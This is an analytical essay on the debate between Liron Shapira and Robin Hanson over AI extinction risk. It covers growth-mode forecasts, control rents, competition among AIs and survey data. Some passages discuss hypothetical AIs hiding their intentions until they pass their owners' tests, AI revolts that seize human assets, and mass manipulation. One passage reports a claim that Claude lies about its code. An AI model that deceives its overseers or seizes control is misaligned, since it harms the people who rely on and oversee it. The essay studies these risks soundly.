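# Liron Shapira's "Contra Hanson on AI Risk" and Robin Hanson's replies

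## What Hanson argued in March 2023 and how the exchange unfolded

Liron Shapira posted the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* on the forum LessWrong in the first days of March 2023. It answers a blog post from a day earlier, in which the economist Robin Hanson explained why he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Hanson replied in the comments, and in July 2024 the two men argued for two hours on Shapira's podcast. Both expect that machines will eventually far surpass people. They disagree about whether this would happen across many competing organisations over years, or inside a single system and too fast for anyone to respond.

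### The two men and the debate of 2008

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, according to AI Impacts' September 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He writes the blog Overcoming Bias and is the author of *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of ems. An em, or whole-brain emulation, is a human mind run as software. Ems come up repeatedly in his writing on AI because he considers them one form advanced AI might take.

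Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. In the notes to one episode, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, he says he is part of PauseAI, a volunteer organisation. In 2023 he placed himself in the camp of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would probably destroy us. Shapira's position had not softened by June 2026, when he recorded *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*. In it he claimed that godlike AI is coming soon, that we will fail to align the first such systems (to make them pursue the goals we intend), and that the outcome would be lethal even if we succeeded.

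The argument between the two camps goes back to 2008. Overcoming Bias was then a group blog written mostly by Hanson and Yudkowsky, according to LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* page. Yudkowsky and other contributors moved to LessWrong when it opened in 2009. In a series of posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", a rapid, local rise of one AI system from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could do this. Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy, as they had before, and neither persuaded the other.

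### The argument of "AI Risk, Again"

Hanson (2023) published *AI risk, again* on 3 March, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that language models had frightened many people, and that some of them were calling for regulation to slow or stop AI until researchers had worked out how to control it. He had written about AI risk many times before and thought it was time to restate his position.

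Hanson begins with economic growth. He sees history as a few growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. If past trends continue, the economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thinks the most likely cause is AI, perhaps in the form of ems and perhaps in some more alien form. A jump to an even faster mode might follow within a year or two.

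This is reasoning from the outside view, or predicting a case from the record of cases judged similar to it. Taking the inside view means predicting a case from a causal model of how it works, which Shapira calls mechanistic reasoning. In the standard example, which Shapira also uses, someone taking the inside view works through the steps of a project and expects to finish in a month, while someone taking the outside view checks how long such projects usually take and predicts a year. Much of the quarrel over Hanson's post is about which view deserves more trust for predicting something that has never happened.

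Hanson next discusses control. The people who run an organisation use their position to benefit themselves at the expense of its owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call these gains rents, and Hanson treats their size as a rough measure of how badly control fails. These control rents are higher at non-profits and publicly held companies than at privately held ones. Political and military leaders also collect them, and sometimes seize a whole country in a coup. People who are culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, typically lose more. But competition between organisations keeps the rents tolerable, even though Hanson considers a large organisation already a kind of superintelligence compared with any individual.

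Once AIs ran most ventures, he argues, biological humans might pay higher rents for imperfect control, because they would be slower and less competent than em AIs and culturally distant from them. AIs that were not ems could be more distant still. Hanson thinks humans could afford this, since a two- or fourfold rise in control rents would still leave them "a rich and growing future". A venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture remained a small part of the world. Ems, if there were any, could do better.

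Hanson says that owners of such ventures should think about control, but that the work goes best when there are real systems in the field to learn from. Until those exist, he would mostly save the resources for later or use them to control today's organisations better. He had made much the same argument in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts.

Hanson turns to foom only after all this. He says most people worried about AI reject his analysis because it assumes that ventures and innovations will stay small relative to the world economy, as they always have. They think one small AI venture might stumble on a single innovation so potent that its system explodes in power. Hanson says that for this to happen, the venture would have to keep the innovation from its rivals throughout, and the system would have to coordinate its own enormous parts well and be a full agent with its own plans and goals.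 It would also have to turn against its owners' aims after passing their tests, either too quickly for them to react or by hiding its intentions beforehand.

Hanson grants that nothing we know rules this out, but he is disappointed that so many people consider it likely. He argues that the arrival of humans, farming and industry may each have come from one innovation, but in each case large parts of the world rose together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. A transition lasting a decade would also give engineers plenty of time to notice a misaligned system through ordinary testing. He also thinks the chatbots that set off the alarm are especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared.

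In the last part of the post, on policy, Hanson recalls earlier waves of anxiety about automation, roughly one every three decades since at least the 1930s, all of them mistaken. He then discusses an argument he compares to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the AI version, even a tiny risk of extinction justifies large cuts in AI progress. Hanson objects that this underestimates the harm from delay by assuming that the same progress would arrive anyway, only later. He fears that progress is more fragile than that. His main example is nuclear power, where he thinks regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios has blocked most of the technology's potential for seventy years. He also doubts that anyone could impose a general slowdown without a troubling degree of central control. He advises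 staying on the current path and working harder on controls once concrete, serious control problems appear.

On 7 March Hanson added a note about an argument some people had made, that models like ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), would match or exceed humans given enough data and hardware. Such a model could also learn many kinds of behaviour if some of the tokens stood for actions. Hanson did not dispute this but denied that it was enough for foom. He wrote that a system would need to be highly competent at designing and testing alternative architectures for itself even to attempt foom, and that it might still fail.

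### Shapira's essay and Hanson's comments

Shapira had already published his rebuttal when Hanson wrote that note. It began as a comment in LessWrong's discussion of Hanson's post and grew into an essay, which Shapira linked to in that discussion on 4 March at 8:08 UTC. He says in the essay that Hanson's work constantly impresses him, with AI risk as the "one weird exception".

Shapira's main complaint is that much of Hanson's post misses the crux, meaning the beliefs that would change his conclusion if they changed. He agrees that control is complicated and that we know little about how to do it. He is alarmed because he also believes that the AI we must control will be vastly more intelligent than any team of humans, that we will probably go extinct if we cannot control it, and that all this is likely to happen within a decade or two. Hanson accepts none of these three premises, so he writes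 about rents and coups in an economy full of capable AIs, as he had in *The Age of Em*. But people in such an economy would already have lived through the arrival of superhuman AI, so if that world ever exists, Shapira says, his most important claims will have turned out false. Hanson's account of how well humans would fare there therefore doesn't help Shapira judge whether they would survive long enough to reach it.

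This seems right as a description of the passages on control rents, but it fits the whole post less well, since Hanson spends about a third of it on foom. Shapira writes at one point that Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap in software do not come up in the post, but further down he quotes the passage on foom and answers it. He also says that Hanson's summary of the worried view would pass an Ideological Turing Test, meaning that Hanson states the view well enough for the people who hold it to recognise it. He does not give Hanson the same credit for the remark about Pascal's wager. Shapira says worried people usually put the risk at 5 per cent or more, and he recalls a survey in which over a third of people working in AI agreed.

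Hanson responded with at least four short comments under the essay. He told Shapira that a system becomes superintelligent only after it has foomed, so its superintelligence cannot explain why the owners failed to notice its early growth. One reader thought companies test their software poorly, and Hanson replied that nearly every business tracks revenue closely and would soon find out if customers were leaving. He also said that Shapira had called his estimates from historical trends arbitrary without offering another basis for estimating how fast AI would grow.

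The fourth comment concerns the complaint about the crux. One reader had agreed with Shapira that a sudden leap was an important crux, but found that disputes about it always sounded like "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever set of past cases suits it. Hanson replied that he had spent much of his post arguing against rapid growth. The reader answered that the post seemed written to convince the average academic or technical person that Yudkowsky was wrong, without addressing what Yudkowsky would consider cruxes, and that *The Age of Em* had addressed those better. This criticism is milder than Shapira's and easier to defend. Hanson did argue against foom in the post, but mostly on the grounds that it has no precedent, which his opponents already expect of an event they consider unique.

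Hanson's known replies to Shapira are these comments, and he seems never to have written a separate reply on Overcoming Bias. He continued to argue the general case elsewhere. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode of 13 March, Hanson and Hanania (2023) spent well over an hour and a half on AI and Hanson's reasons for doubting foom. When a reader asked under Hanson's own post whether he would invite Yudkowsky to a second debate, Hanson answered that the invitation was generally open.

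### The debate of July 2024

Shapira took up Yudkowsky's old argument with Hanson in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a 129-minute episode of Doom Debates dated 8 July 2024. By Shapira's account, the episode starts where Hanson and Yudkowsky left off in 2008. Shapira and Hanson discussed Hanson's growth trends and the prospects for aligning AI, as well as matters neither had raised in March 2023, such as whether humans owe their success to better brains or to culture.

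In a tweet of April 2023, Shapira (2023) put his P(doom), his probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at 45 per cent and Hanson's at below 1 per cent. When he later announced their debate on LessWrong, he gave his own as around 50 per cent and Hanson's, again, as below 1 per cent. Hanson arrives at his figure by treating foom as a chain of seven assumptions, each somewhat unlikely, that must all hold.

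Four days after the debate, Doom Debates released a second episode, *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), in which Shapira reviewed the recording. He also published a written version, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, where he explains that in debates he tries to find the crux and get both sides to agree on what it is, rather than to win or convert his guests. Some listeners thought the debate was more like an interview. Shapira partly agreed, because Hanson's position rests on so many connected beliefs that Shapira had spent much of the time laying them out.

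The written version is the most convenient record of the conversation, but it favours its author. Shapira kept the 30 per cent that he considered most substantive, and between the excerpts he added counterarguments he had worked out while listening again for five hours. He says these are better than the ones he made at the time, and Hanson had no chance to answer them.

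## What past growth and past automation scares can predict

Hanson's forecast of a decade-long transition began with curve-fitting. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he looked for a simple growth pattern that would reproduce 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that period, so he relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred it from population. De Long reasoned that people before industry lived near subsistence and their numbers therefore roughly tracked what they produced.

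### From doubling times to a decade

Hanson tried two models. In the four-term model, world output is the sum of four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate, so that a fast grower starts out negligible and eventually swamps the rest. The three-term model has one quantity fewer and extra parameters for how abruptly one economy takes over from another. If the old economy has size x and the new one size y, the total is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Setting a to 1 gives the plain sum, a larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson took this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other along. His revision of May 2000 has these doubling times:

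| Growth mode | Four-term model | Three-term model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The intermediate mode has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot otherwise produce a slow industrial revolution, and he preferred the three-term model. But in later writing he uses fifteen years for industry.

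Hanson forecasts the next jump in growth by treating each past jump as a sample of what it might look like. The four-term model gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which jump one copies. The three-term model gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his short message announcing the work, gave a range of one month to four years. By 2023 he was writing of a few months, and according to Shapira's account of their debate, his main scenario was a fall from fifteen years to two months, a 90-fold speed-up. An economy that doubles every two months becomes 64 times as large in a year, compared with growth of 4.7 per cent when doubling takes fifteen years.

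The decade estimate comes from a different pattern, which Hanson described for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Each switch took much less time than the old economy took to double. Farming took over within a few millennia, when the hunting economy had been doubling every quarter of a million years. Industry took over within a few centuries, when the farming economy had been doubling every 900 years. By the same rule, an economy that doubles every fifteen years should complete its next switch in under fifteen. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives a shorter estimate of about five years, as does the Overcoming Bias post *Flexible Law Wins*, on the grounds that past switches took no more than a quarter of a doubling time.

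But the rule gives only an upper limit on how long a switch takes, and the two past switches were shorter than that limit by very different amounts. If "a few" means three, the industrial switch took a third of a farming doubling time, and the farming switch took little more than a hundredth of a hunting one. Applied to a fifteen-year doubling time, the industrial ratio gives five years and the farming ratio about nine weeks. Hanson himself says that a switch as rapid as the farming one would be more sudden. A decade is therefore at the slow end of what his own evidence allows, yet he uses that figure when he argues that ordinary testing would catch a misaligned system in time.

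Hanson tested his models against the past, using only data up to 1900. The four-term model predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual figure was 37. The three-term model predicts only 22, mainly because it puts the industrial takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. But the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so he was testing whether the models could extend an existing growth mode, not whether they could foresee a new one. The three-term model also implied that growth would drift towards a six-year doubling time, yet world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that hardly anyone in this literature, Hanson included, systematically measures how well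 the models fit the data.

Hanson also proposes a cause. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* notes that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, but the capital is of little use without workers, who take far longer to raise. If machines could replace almost all workers, factories could produce labour too, and the economy might double every month or so. Economists call this an AK model, because output is the capital stock K multiplied by a constant A.

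That conclusion is fragile too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that if output depends on K raised to some power, steady exponential growth requires the power to be exactly 1. If the power is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually take over, and if it is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Replacing Hanson's trends with a causal model of growth can therefore produce forecasts that vary just as widely.

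### A bomb on New York

Shapira wants a causal model. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he complains that he cannot find the rule of inference Hanson uses to get from the trend to the forecast. Suppose, he writes, that the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York City, and we have to predict whether this will cause human extinction. We would work out the physical effects of the blast and the economic effects of losing a region 300 miles wide. It would be odd to object that the bomb would transform the world economy in minutes, when past transitions took far longer. Yet Shapira sees nothing in the method of extrapolating trends that rules out this objection.

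He suspects that the only way to know the trend is irrelevant is to cheat by analysing the bomb mechanistically first. If we conclude that everyone would die within minutes, we dismiss growth trends as the wrong model for a freak event. If we conclude that the economy would carry on, with the main effects felt ten years later, we go back to using the trends. In both cases we have already used causal reasoning to decide whether the trends apply.

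Shapira deals in a similar way with the project that overruns its one-month plan, an example of the planning fallacy. Checking past projects helps, he says, because we know our plans are biased and need correcting. He doesn't think this shows that we can learn much from trends in general. In his view, science advances by finding models that predict more observations from less information, and we shouldn't believe a model just because a future case resembles past ones.

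The bomb example is persuasive that doubling times can't be used to predict whether something will kill everyone, because that depends on what it does to people. It is less persuasive about speed, because nobody in the example needs to estimate how fast an economy will accelerate. Hanson does, and earlier accelerations are at least some evidence. His estimate that an economy-wide transition would take a decade therefore still stands. But a ten-year transition can still end badly, and the estimate applies only if AI arrives as an economy-wide transition, which Hanson and Shapira disagree about.

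Shapira's account of the planning fallacy also seems too narrow. An insurer can price a policy from accident records without a causal model of any driver and without suspecting anyone of bias. This works because the insurer has records of so many drivers, and Hanson has far fewer transitions to work from.

A reader in LessWrong's discussion of Hanson's post made much the same objection. The reader wrote that anyone predicting a fourth transition from three data points should give massive error bars, unless they also have a model with few adjustable parts. The reader granted only that the next transition will probably be quicker than the earlier ones. Another reader thought everything depends on which trends one extrapolates, and that anyone who has thought hard about which are fundamental already has a model. Hanson's answers in the 2024 debate lend this second view some support. When Shapira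 asked what had been doubling before there was an economy, Hanson said he had looked for whatever turned out to foreshadow the next transition, which was brain size before humans and genome size before brains. He was willing to drop both and keep only world output, but that leaves him with three growth modes.

When Hanson complained that Shapira had no other basis for estimating rates, he added that he found it hard to take seriously a scenario that combines several unlikely assumptions supported only by logical possibility. Shapira answered that he believes some possible AI designs could easily plan their way to almost any outcome. He also believes these designs are simple, because engineering the physical world isn't a hard problem in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. He asked why the path from today to the first such algorithm should be long.

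That claim is about what could exist and doesn't include a rate. Simple ideas can take a long time to find. Natural selection can be explained in a paragraph, but nobody set it out persuasively until 1858. Hanson is right that only he has a method for estimating the speed of the transition, though his evidence is consistent with anything from weeks to years.

In the debate, Shapira questioned the use of time as the horizontal axis. He argued that human brains stayed much the same through hunting, farming and industry, so Hanson's curves describe growth with a fixed amount of "optimisation power", the ability to steer the future towards a chosen outcome. Once AI starts to improve the optimiser itself, growth could outpace any exponential. Hanson replied that many things changed at every past transition, that each transition removed some limiting factor, and that growth between transitions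 was still roughly exponential. A jump to two-month doublings would already be a large break with the present.

Shapira still expects something faster, but he writes that his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even years or decades would be quick enough for disaster if people could neither align AI nor catch up with it. The speed estimate matters more to Hanson's argument, which relies on people having time to notice and respond.

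### Whether anyone would have noticed the rise of humans

Shapira also asked Hanson how his method, applied at the dawn of humanity, would have predicted the power that humans have now. Hanson said that an observer could have seen early humans spreading innovations among themselves faster than other animals did, and could have predicted that this would accelerate. The separate jumps would have been harder to foresee.

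Shapira suggested that the method would have missed what was coming, and so might be missing AI now. Hanson admitted to a lot of uncertainty, but asked how that led to a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying within a generation. He said that anyone watching the right thing could have seen past accelerations as they began. Someone tracking all mammals together might have missed humans, who at first doubled only every quarter of a million years. But today we track world growth in detail, and he expected the next acceleration to take about five years, not a weekend.

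Shapira developed his answer after the debate. He imagines a tiger species that notices, in the late 1700s, that the human economy is speeding up. The tigers have a few decades to react, but they adapt by natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. To save themselves, they would have had to act when humans were still telling stories around campfires. Shapira thinks we are already in the same position as the tigers in the late 1700s.

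Hanson partly anticipated this when he told Shapira that other species a million years ago were very poor at monitoring threats and coordinating against them, and had no councils watching for cyberattacks. This is a fair reply to the analogy, since people can change course within years and don't have to wait for genetic evolution, but it leaves open how much warning they would get.

In the 2000 version of his paper, Hanson worked through an imaginary transition in which growth first picks up noticeably in 2041. That year the growth rate rises by 6 per cent, from about 4.7 to 5.0 per cent for an economy that had been doubling every fifteen years. Ordinary swings in world growth are larger. Within six years the economy has grown by a bigger factor than in the previous two million years. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum has a gentler version, patterned on the industrial revolution, in which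 three years pass between the first clear departure from normal fluctuations and an economy that doubles annually. People tracking growth would probably see such an acceleration, as Hanson says, but on his numbers they would have only about three years to respond.

### Automation scares and the threshold

Hanson's other historical argument is about the false alarms over automation that have recurred since the 1930s. He wrote that each began when impressive demonstrations led many people to fear that machines would soon take over all human labour.

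The worry goes back at least to David Ricardo, an economist of the early nineteenth century. In a June 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, one speaker imagined waking Ricardo and telling him that machines had taken the jobs he was worried about. The speaker thought Ricardo would be surprised to hear that the prime-age employment rate in 2026 was the highest ever apart from 2000. Ricardo had not foreseen that automated goods would become cheap and that people would spend the savings on services, which created new jobs.

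Shapira doesn't count any of this as evidence. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* he says there is a critical threshold around human-level intelligence, beyond which we slide rapidly and uncontrollably towards disaster. He says the effects of AI below that level have no bearing on his main concern. He compares our situation to a spaceship nearing a black hole's event horizon and to a pile of uranium nearing the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

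If there is such a threshold, earlier calm should not reassure us. But past automation scares suggest that being impressed by a demonstration is a poor sign that the threshold is near, and Hanson was writing for people who had just been impressed by ChatGPT. The uranium comparison also supports him a little. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they knew what to measure, so they could count neutrons as the pile grew and work out in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining.

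Hanson cannot rely on the false alarms indefinitely, since he too expects AI to dominate the economy at some point in the next few centuries. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he also described a threshold past which machines would take over many tasks at once. He pictured the tasks people do as land and the abilities of machines as a rising sea, which usually covers a little of the shore at a time. If the sea reached a wide plateau of tasks that machines could almost do, a small further rise would flood all of it. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were ems, whose abilities would be close to ours on most tasks. Job losses would then stay modest until shortly before they became enormous, which is a problem for his proposal to watch job losses for a warning.

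### Hanson's warning signs in 2026

In a 2019 interview, summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson said that concrete signs of problems would appear before it was too late. In the 2024 debate he told Shapira that his main measure was when AI could do most jobs more cost-effectively than people. He thought it "not at all crazy" that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. He has also named AI suppliers' revenue as a sign to watch. Shapira would rather track how many kinds of task AI can handle and how well. His example was self-driving cars, which had not displaced many drivers but could already drive in San Francisco.

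Employment in 2026 has so far looked much as Hanson would expect. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market. *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also found no sign of economy-wide job destruction, though he thought entry-level jobs would probably suffer. In September the economist Noah Smith made a similar case in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), calling the belief that AI mainly displaces workers an article of faith among the technology people he knows in San Francisco. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) offers one possible explanation, that AI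 will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Hanson's measure, however, concerns what AI can do, while employment figures depend on what employers have chosen to do with it. Furman (2026), who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's thirty-five did then. Many friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of this claim, and Furman says he may be wrong. If he is right, AI could already replace up to 70 per cent of the posts in that office, but employment figures would not change until someone decided to cut staff.

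Testing AI on sample tasks does not easily solve this problem. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even costly, realistic benchmarks like OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped build, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do our jobs.

Revenue has a different weakness, because it measures what customers pay, and the price of a given AI capability has been falling fast. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, quotes estimates that US AI computing capacity grew by more than 200 per cent a year, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290 per cent in 2024 and 2,271 per cent in 2025. That is nearly 24-fold each year, while conventional statistics recorded slow nominal growth in the sector. The quality adjustment relies on assumptions about how quickly training gets cheaper, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still,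 someone tracking only revenue would have missed most of the growth in output.

The world economy is also nowhere near the annual doubling that Hanson expects a few years into a transition. By the standard he set in 2024, he has little reason to change his mind. Shapira can't take much reassurance from a fairly calm labour market in 2026, because it is consistent with his expectation that people will have too little time to react once the jobs data change.

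## Whether competition, law and later effort can keep AI under control

Besides relying on early warning, Hanson thinks that people already live among superintelligences and know how to keep them in check. In the 2024 debate he said that corporations are far better than any individual at marketing and product design, and constantly try to trick us into bad jobs and purchases. In his view, we cope because corporations compete for us as customers and workers, and politicians compete to run the government. He asked why AIs could not work the same way.

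### Large organisations and rival AIs

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira grants that large organisations are "somewhat superintelligent". But he expects AI to be much more intelligent, so he thinks our ability to manage the difficulty of aligning a group of people is very little evidence that we can align AI. After the 2024 debate, he explained that a corporation that tried to overthrow the government would still have only so many employees, with ordinary human brains. He has in mind an AI that can copy itself a billion times, with each copy far better than the best human at everything.

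Corporations are also made up of people, who can refuse an order, quit or go to the police. These people provide some of the restraint on corporations that Hanson attributes to competition, and an organisation staffed by copies of one AI would not have them.

In his June 2022 blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argued that competition limits harm. People help and hurt each other mostly through relationships, he writes, such as those between employer and employee or between one army and another. An employer can't exploit workers too badly if they can leave, and each army has to take all the others into account. As AIs take over these roles, Hanson expects the same limits to hold, because a clever AI will have clever AI competitors and humans will have AI advisers. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, for example, the firm would quickly notice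 and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup, which firms and governments already know how to guard against. He says he isn't especially threatened if someone else loses control of their firm. Where an accident could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, liability insurance can cover their losses.

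Insurance works only if people survive to pay and collect claims, so it suits the failures Hanson expects but is no use against the one Shapira fears.

Hanson is just as relaxed about ordinary disloyalty, because he thinks humans could afford much higher control rents. If managers now keep a tenth of what an owner's assets earn, for example, a fourfold rise in that share would cut the owner's share from 90 per cent to 60. In an economy that doubles every few months, the owner would be better off than before after a single doubling. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (April 2023), he added that economists who study these rents have so far found no support for the idea that they grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and humans. But those economists have studied people working for people, so they have had no very large gaps to examine. The arithmetic also holds only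 if the AI takes a share of the income and leaves the assets alone.

In the debate, Shapira tried to show how people could lose control even in an economy full of competing firms. He imagined a future model, GPT-10, that gives a business owner a script for making more money. The owner runs it, and the plan is too powerful for anyone to stop. Hanson replied that businesses already hire consultants, some of whom give bad advice, and that everyone else would have AIs protecting them from the consequences. When Shapira described an AI manipulating everybody on the internet at once, Hanson said this might be a worry if there were only one such AI, but that there would be billions of similar ability.

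Shapira's later commentary doesn't really answer this, because it doesn't explain why the AIs wouldn't stop one another. He writes that within a short period, perhaps a year, the newest AIs will all become vastly smarter than humans, and that humans will then have no influence over the future. That explains only why humans couldn't stop the AIs.

One commenter under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* doubted that there would be many independent rival AIs. The markets for operating system kernels, browser engines and search engines each have three to five major suppliers, and the commenter thought a single AI would probably take more than 40 per cent of its market. Hanson's billions of AIs could then be copies of a few models.

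A critic who discussed Hanson's 2022 post on LessWrong argued that rivals can shut out a weaker party without being friends. European powers fought each other constantly and still divided Africa among themselves. Hanson answered that horses did not build humans and place each one in the service of a particular horse. The critic then imagined Atlantis, an island whose people import European goods and workers but forbid themselves to understand European ideas. The Europeans arrive as servants, on terms the Atlanteans choose. By 1800 they outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The critic found it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

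A reader of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended Hanson by arguing that smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't see themselves as one side, and that AIs might not either. Another reader replied that this assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result would probably be much the same for us. That seems right. AIs that serve different owners would have good reason to oppose a rogue system, but only if most of them really do serve their owners, so competition can make imperfect control good enough but can't replace it.

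### Waiting for real systems

Hanson's case for leaving most work on controlling AI until later starts from the same expectation of gradual, competitive progress. He wrote in March 2023 that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations, weapons and other technology of the twentieth century. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he allowed for exceptions, such as a choice that has to be made unusually early, and said the question is mostly whether AI is such an exception.

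Shapira agrees with the comparison on the difficulty of control. But he thinks nothing in 1500 matched the three premises that Hanson rejects, about the AI's intelligence, the danger of extinction and the short timetable. He expects the AI to be smarter than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each thinking a hundred times faster than real time.

The strongest objections to Hanson's advice are the danger of extinction and the short timetable. People can learn from deployed systems only if they survive the first serious failures, and saving helps only if the money has time to grow. At a return of 5 per cent a year, money takes about 14 years to double, so someone who expects the crisis within a decade gains little by investing first and loses years of possible research. Hanson wrote in 2022 that he was puzzled by experts who reject Yudkowsky's sudden leap but still want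 to work on control now. A short timetable would be reason enough for that work, even if progress were smooth.

By Hanson's own reasoning, control work makes more sense now than it did in 2023. He said we should wait for concrete control problems, so that engineers would have real systems to learn from, and by 2026 they had them. In a conference session that Shapira (2026) recorded that June, a participant who was hopeful about alignment said that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, lies about writing good code, and blamed developers for specifying the wrong goal. This fault is small, but it is a concrete control problem in a system people use.

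### Pascal's wager and the surveys

Hanson's comparison with Pascal's wager assumes that worried people are acting on a tiny risk. Shapira had objected that over a third of people working in AI put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, show that the share is higher, at half or more of respondents. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys since 2016, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the median probability respondents gave for human extinction or a similar outcome has always been at least 5 per cent, whatever the year or the wording.

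*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, the largest with published results. The survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results were not yet out when Grace wrote the FAQ.

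Shapira was wrong to call this a "near-term" risk. One version of the question covers the next hundred years, and others set no date. The questions also cover permanent and severe disempowerment, so some respondents may have been imagining that humans survive but lose power.

Only 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. However, the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence against a biased sample, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

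Pascal's wager is thus a poor description of what worried people believe, and it doesn't fit Hanson's own estimate of 1 per cent very well either. Even a risk of one in a thousand would mean eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and governments regulate much smaller dangers.

Hanson has a better argument about what we lose through caution. In a second Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (August 2023), he lists nuclear energy, genetic engineering and creative financial assets as technologies that fear has held back. He thinks it is no coincidence that computers, which people didn't much fear, have progressed the most. He writes that with less restraint we might have had a few more accidents but a better world overall. Nuclear power does suggest that regulation can hold back a useful technology for decades. But a few more accidents are acceptable only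 if people can recover from each of them, and Shapira denies that this is true of AI.

The researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey don't clearly side with either man on policy. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, which offers little support for the general slowdown that Hanson opposes. But they broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have higher priority, contrary to his advice to leave most of it for later.

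### Descendants under a shared law

Hanson also suspects that much of the fear of AI is prejudice. In the April essay he calls this "othering", which means treating a group as a threat because it is different. He expects something like "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply AIs, and law and competition push them to keep their AIs well behaved. Where failures might hurt outsiders more than the firms responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

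He then considers two kinds of AI revolt. In the mild kind, AIs seize only the ownership of themselves. Because AIs can multiply so easily, he expects their wages to stay near subsistence, so owning one wouldn't be worth much. Humans could therefore free AIs at little cost and live well off their other assets. He warns against enslaving AIs that might resent it, since a slave revolt could be very destructive.

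In a "grabby" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would take those other assets too, and most humans might die. Hanson says this could happen with or without AI. Working adults today, for example, could kill all the retirees and take what they own. He thinks they are held back mainly by fear of punishment and of making it easier for others to follow, perhaps with themselves as the victims, rather than by altruism. He argues that AIs would have the same reasons for restraint.

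The retirees are a weak example, though. Workers have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become a human. Fear of later revolutions would restrain AIs only if an attack on humans made attacks on other AIs more likely, but AIs could easily agree to treat biological humans as a special case.

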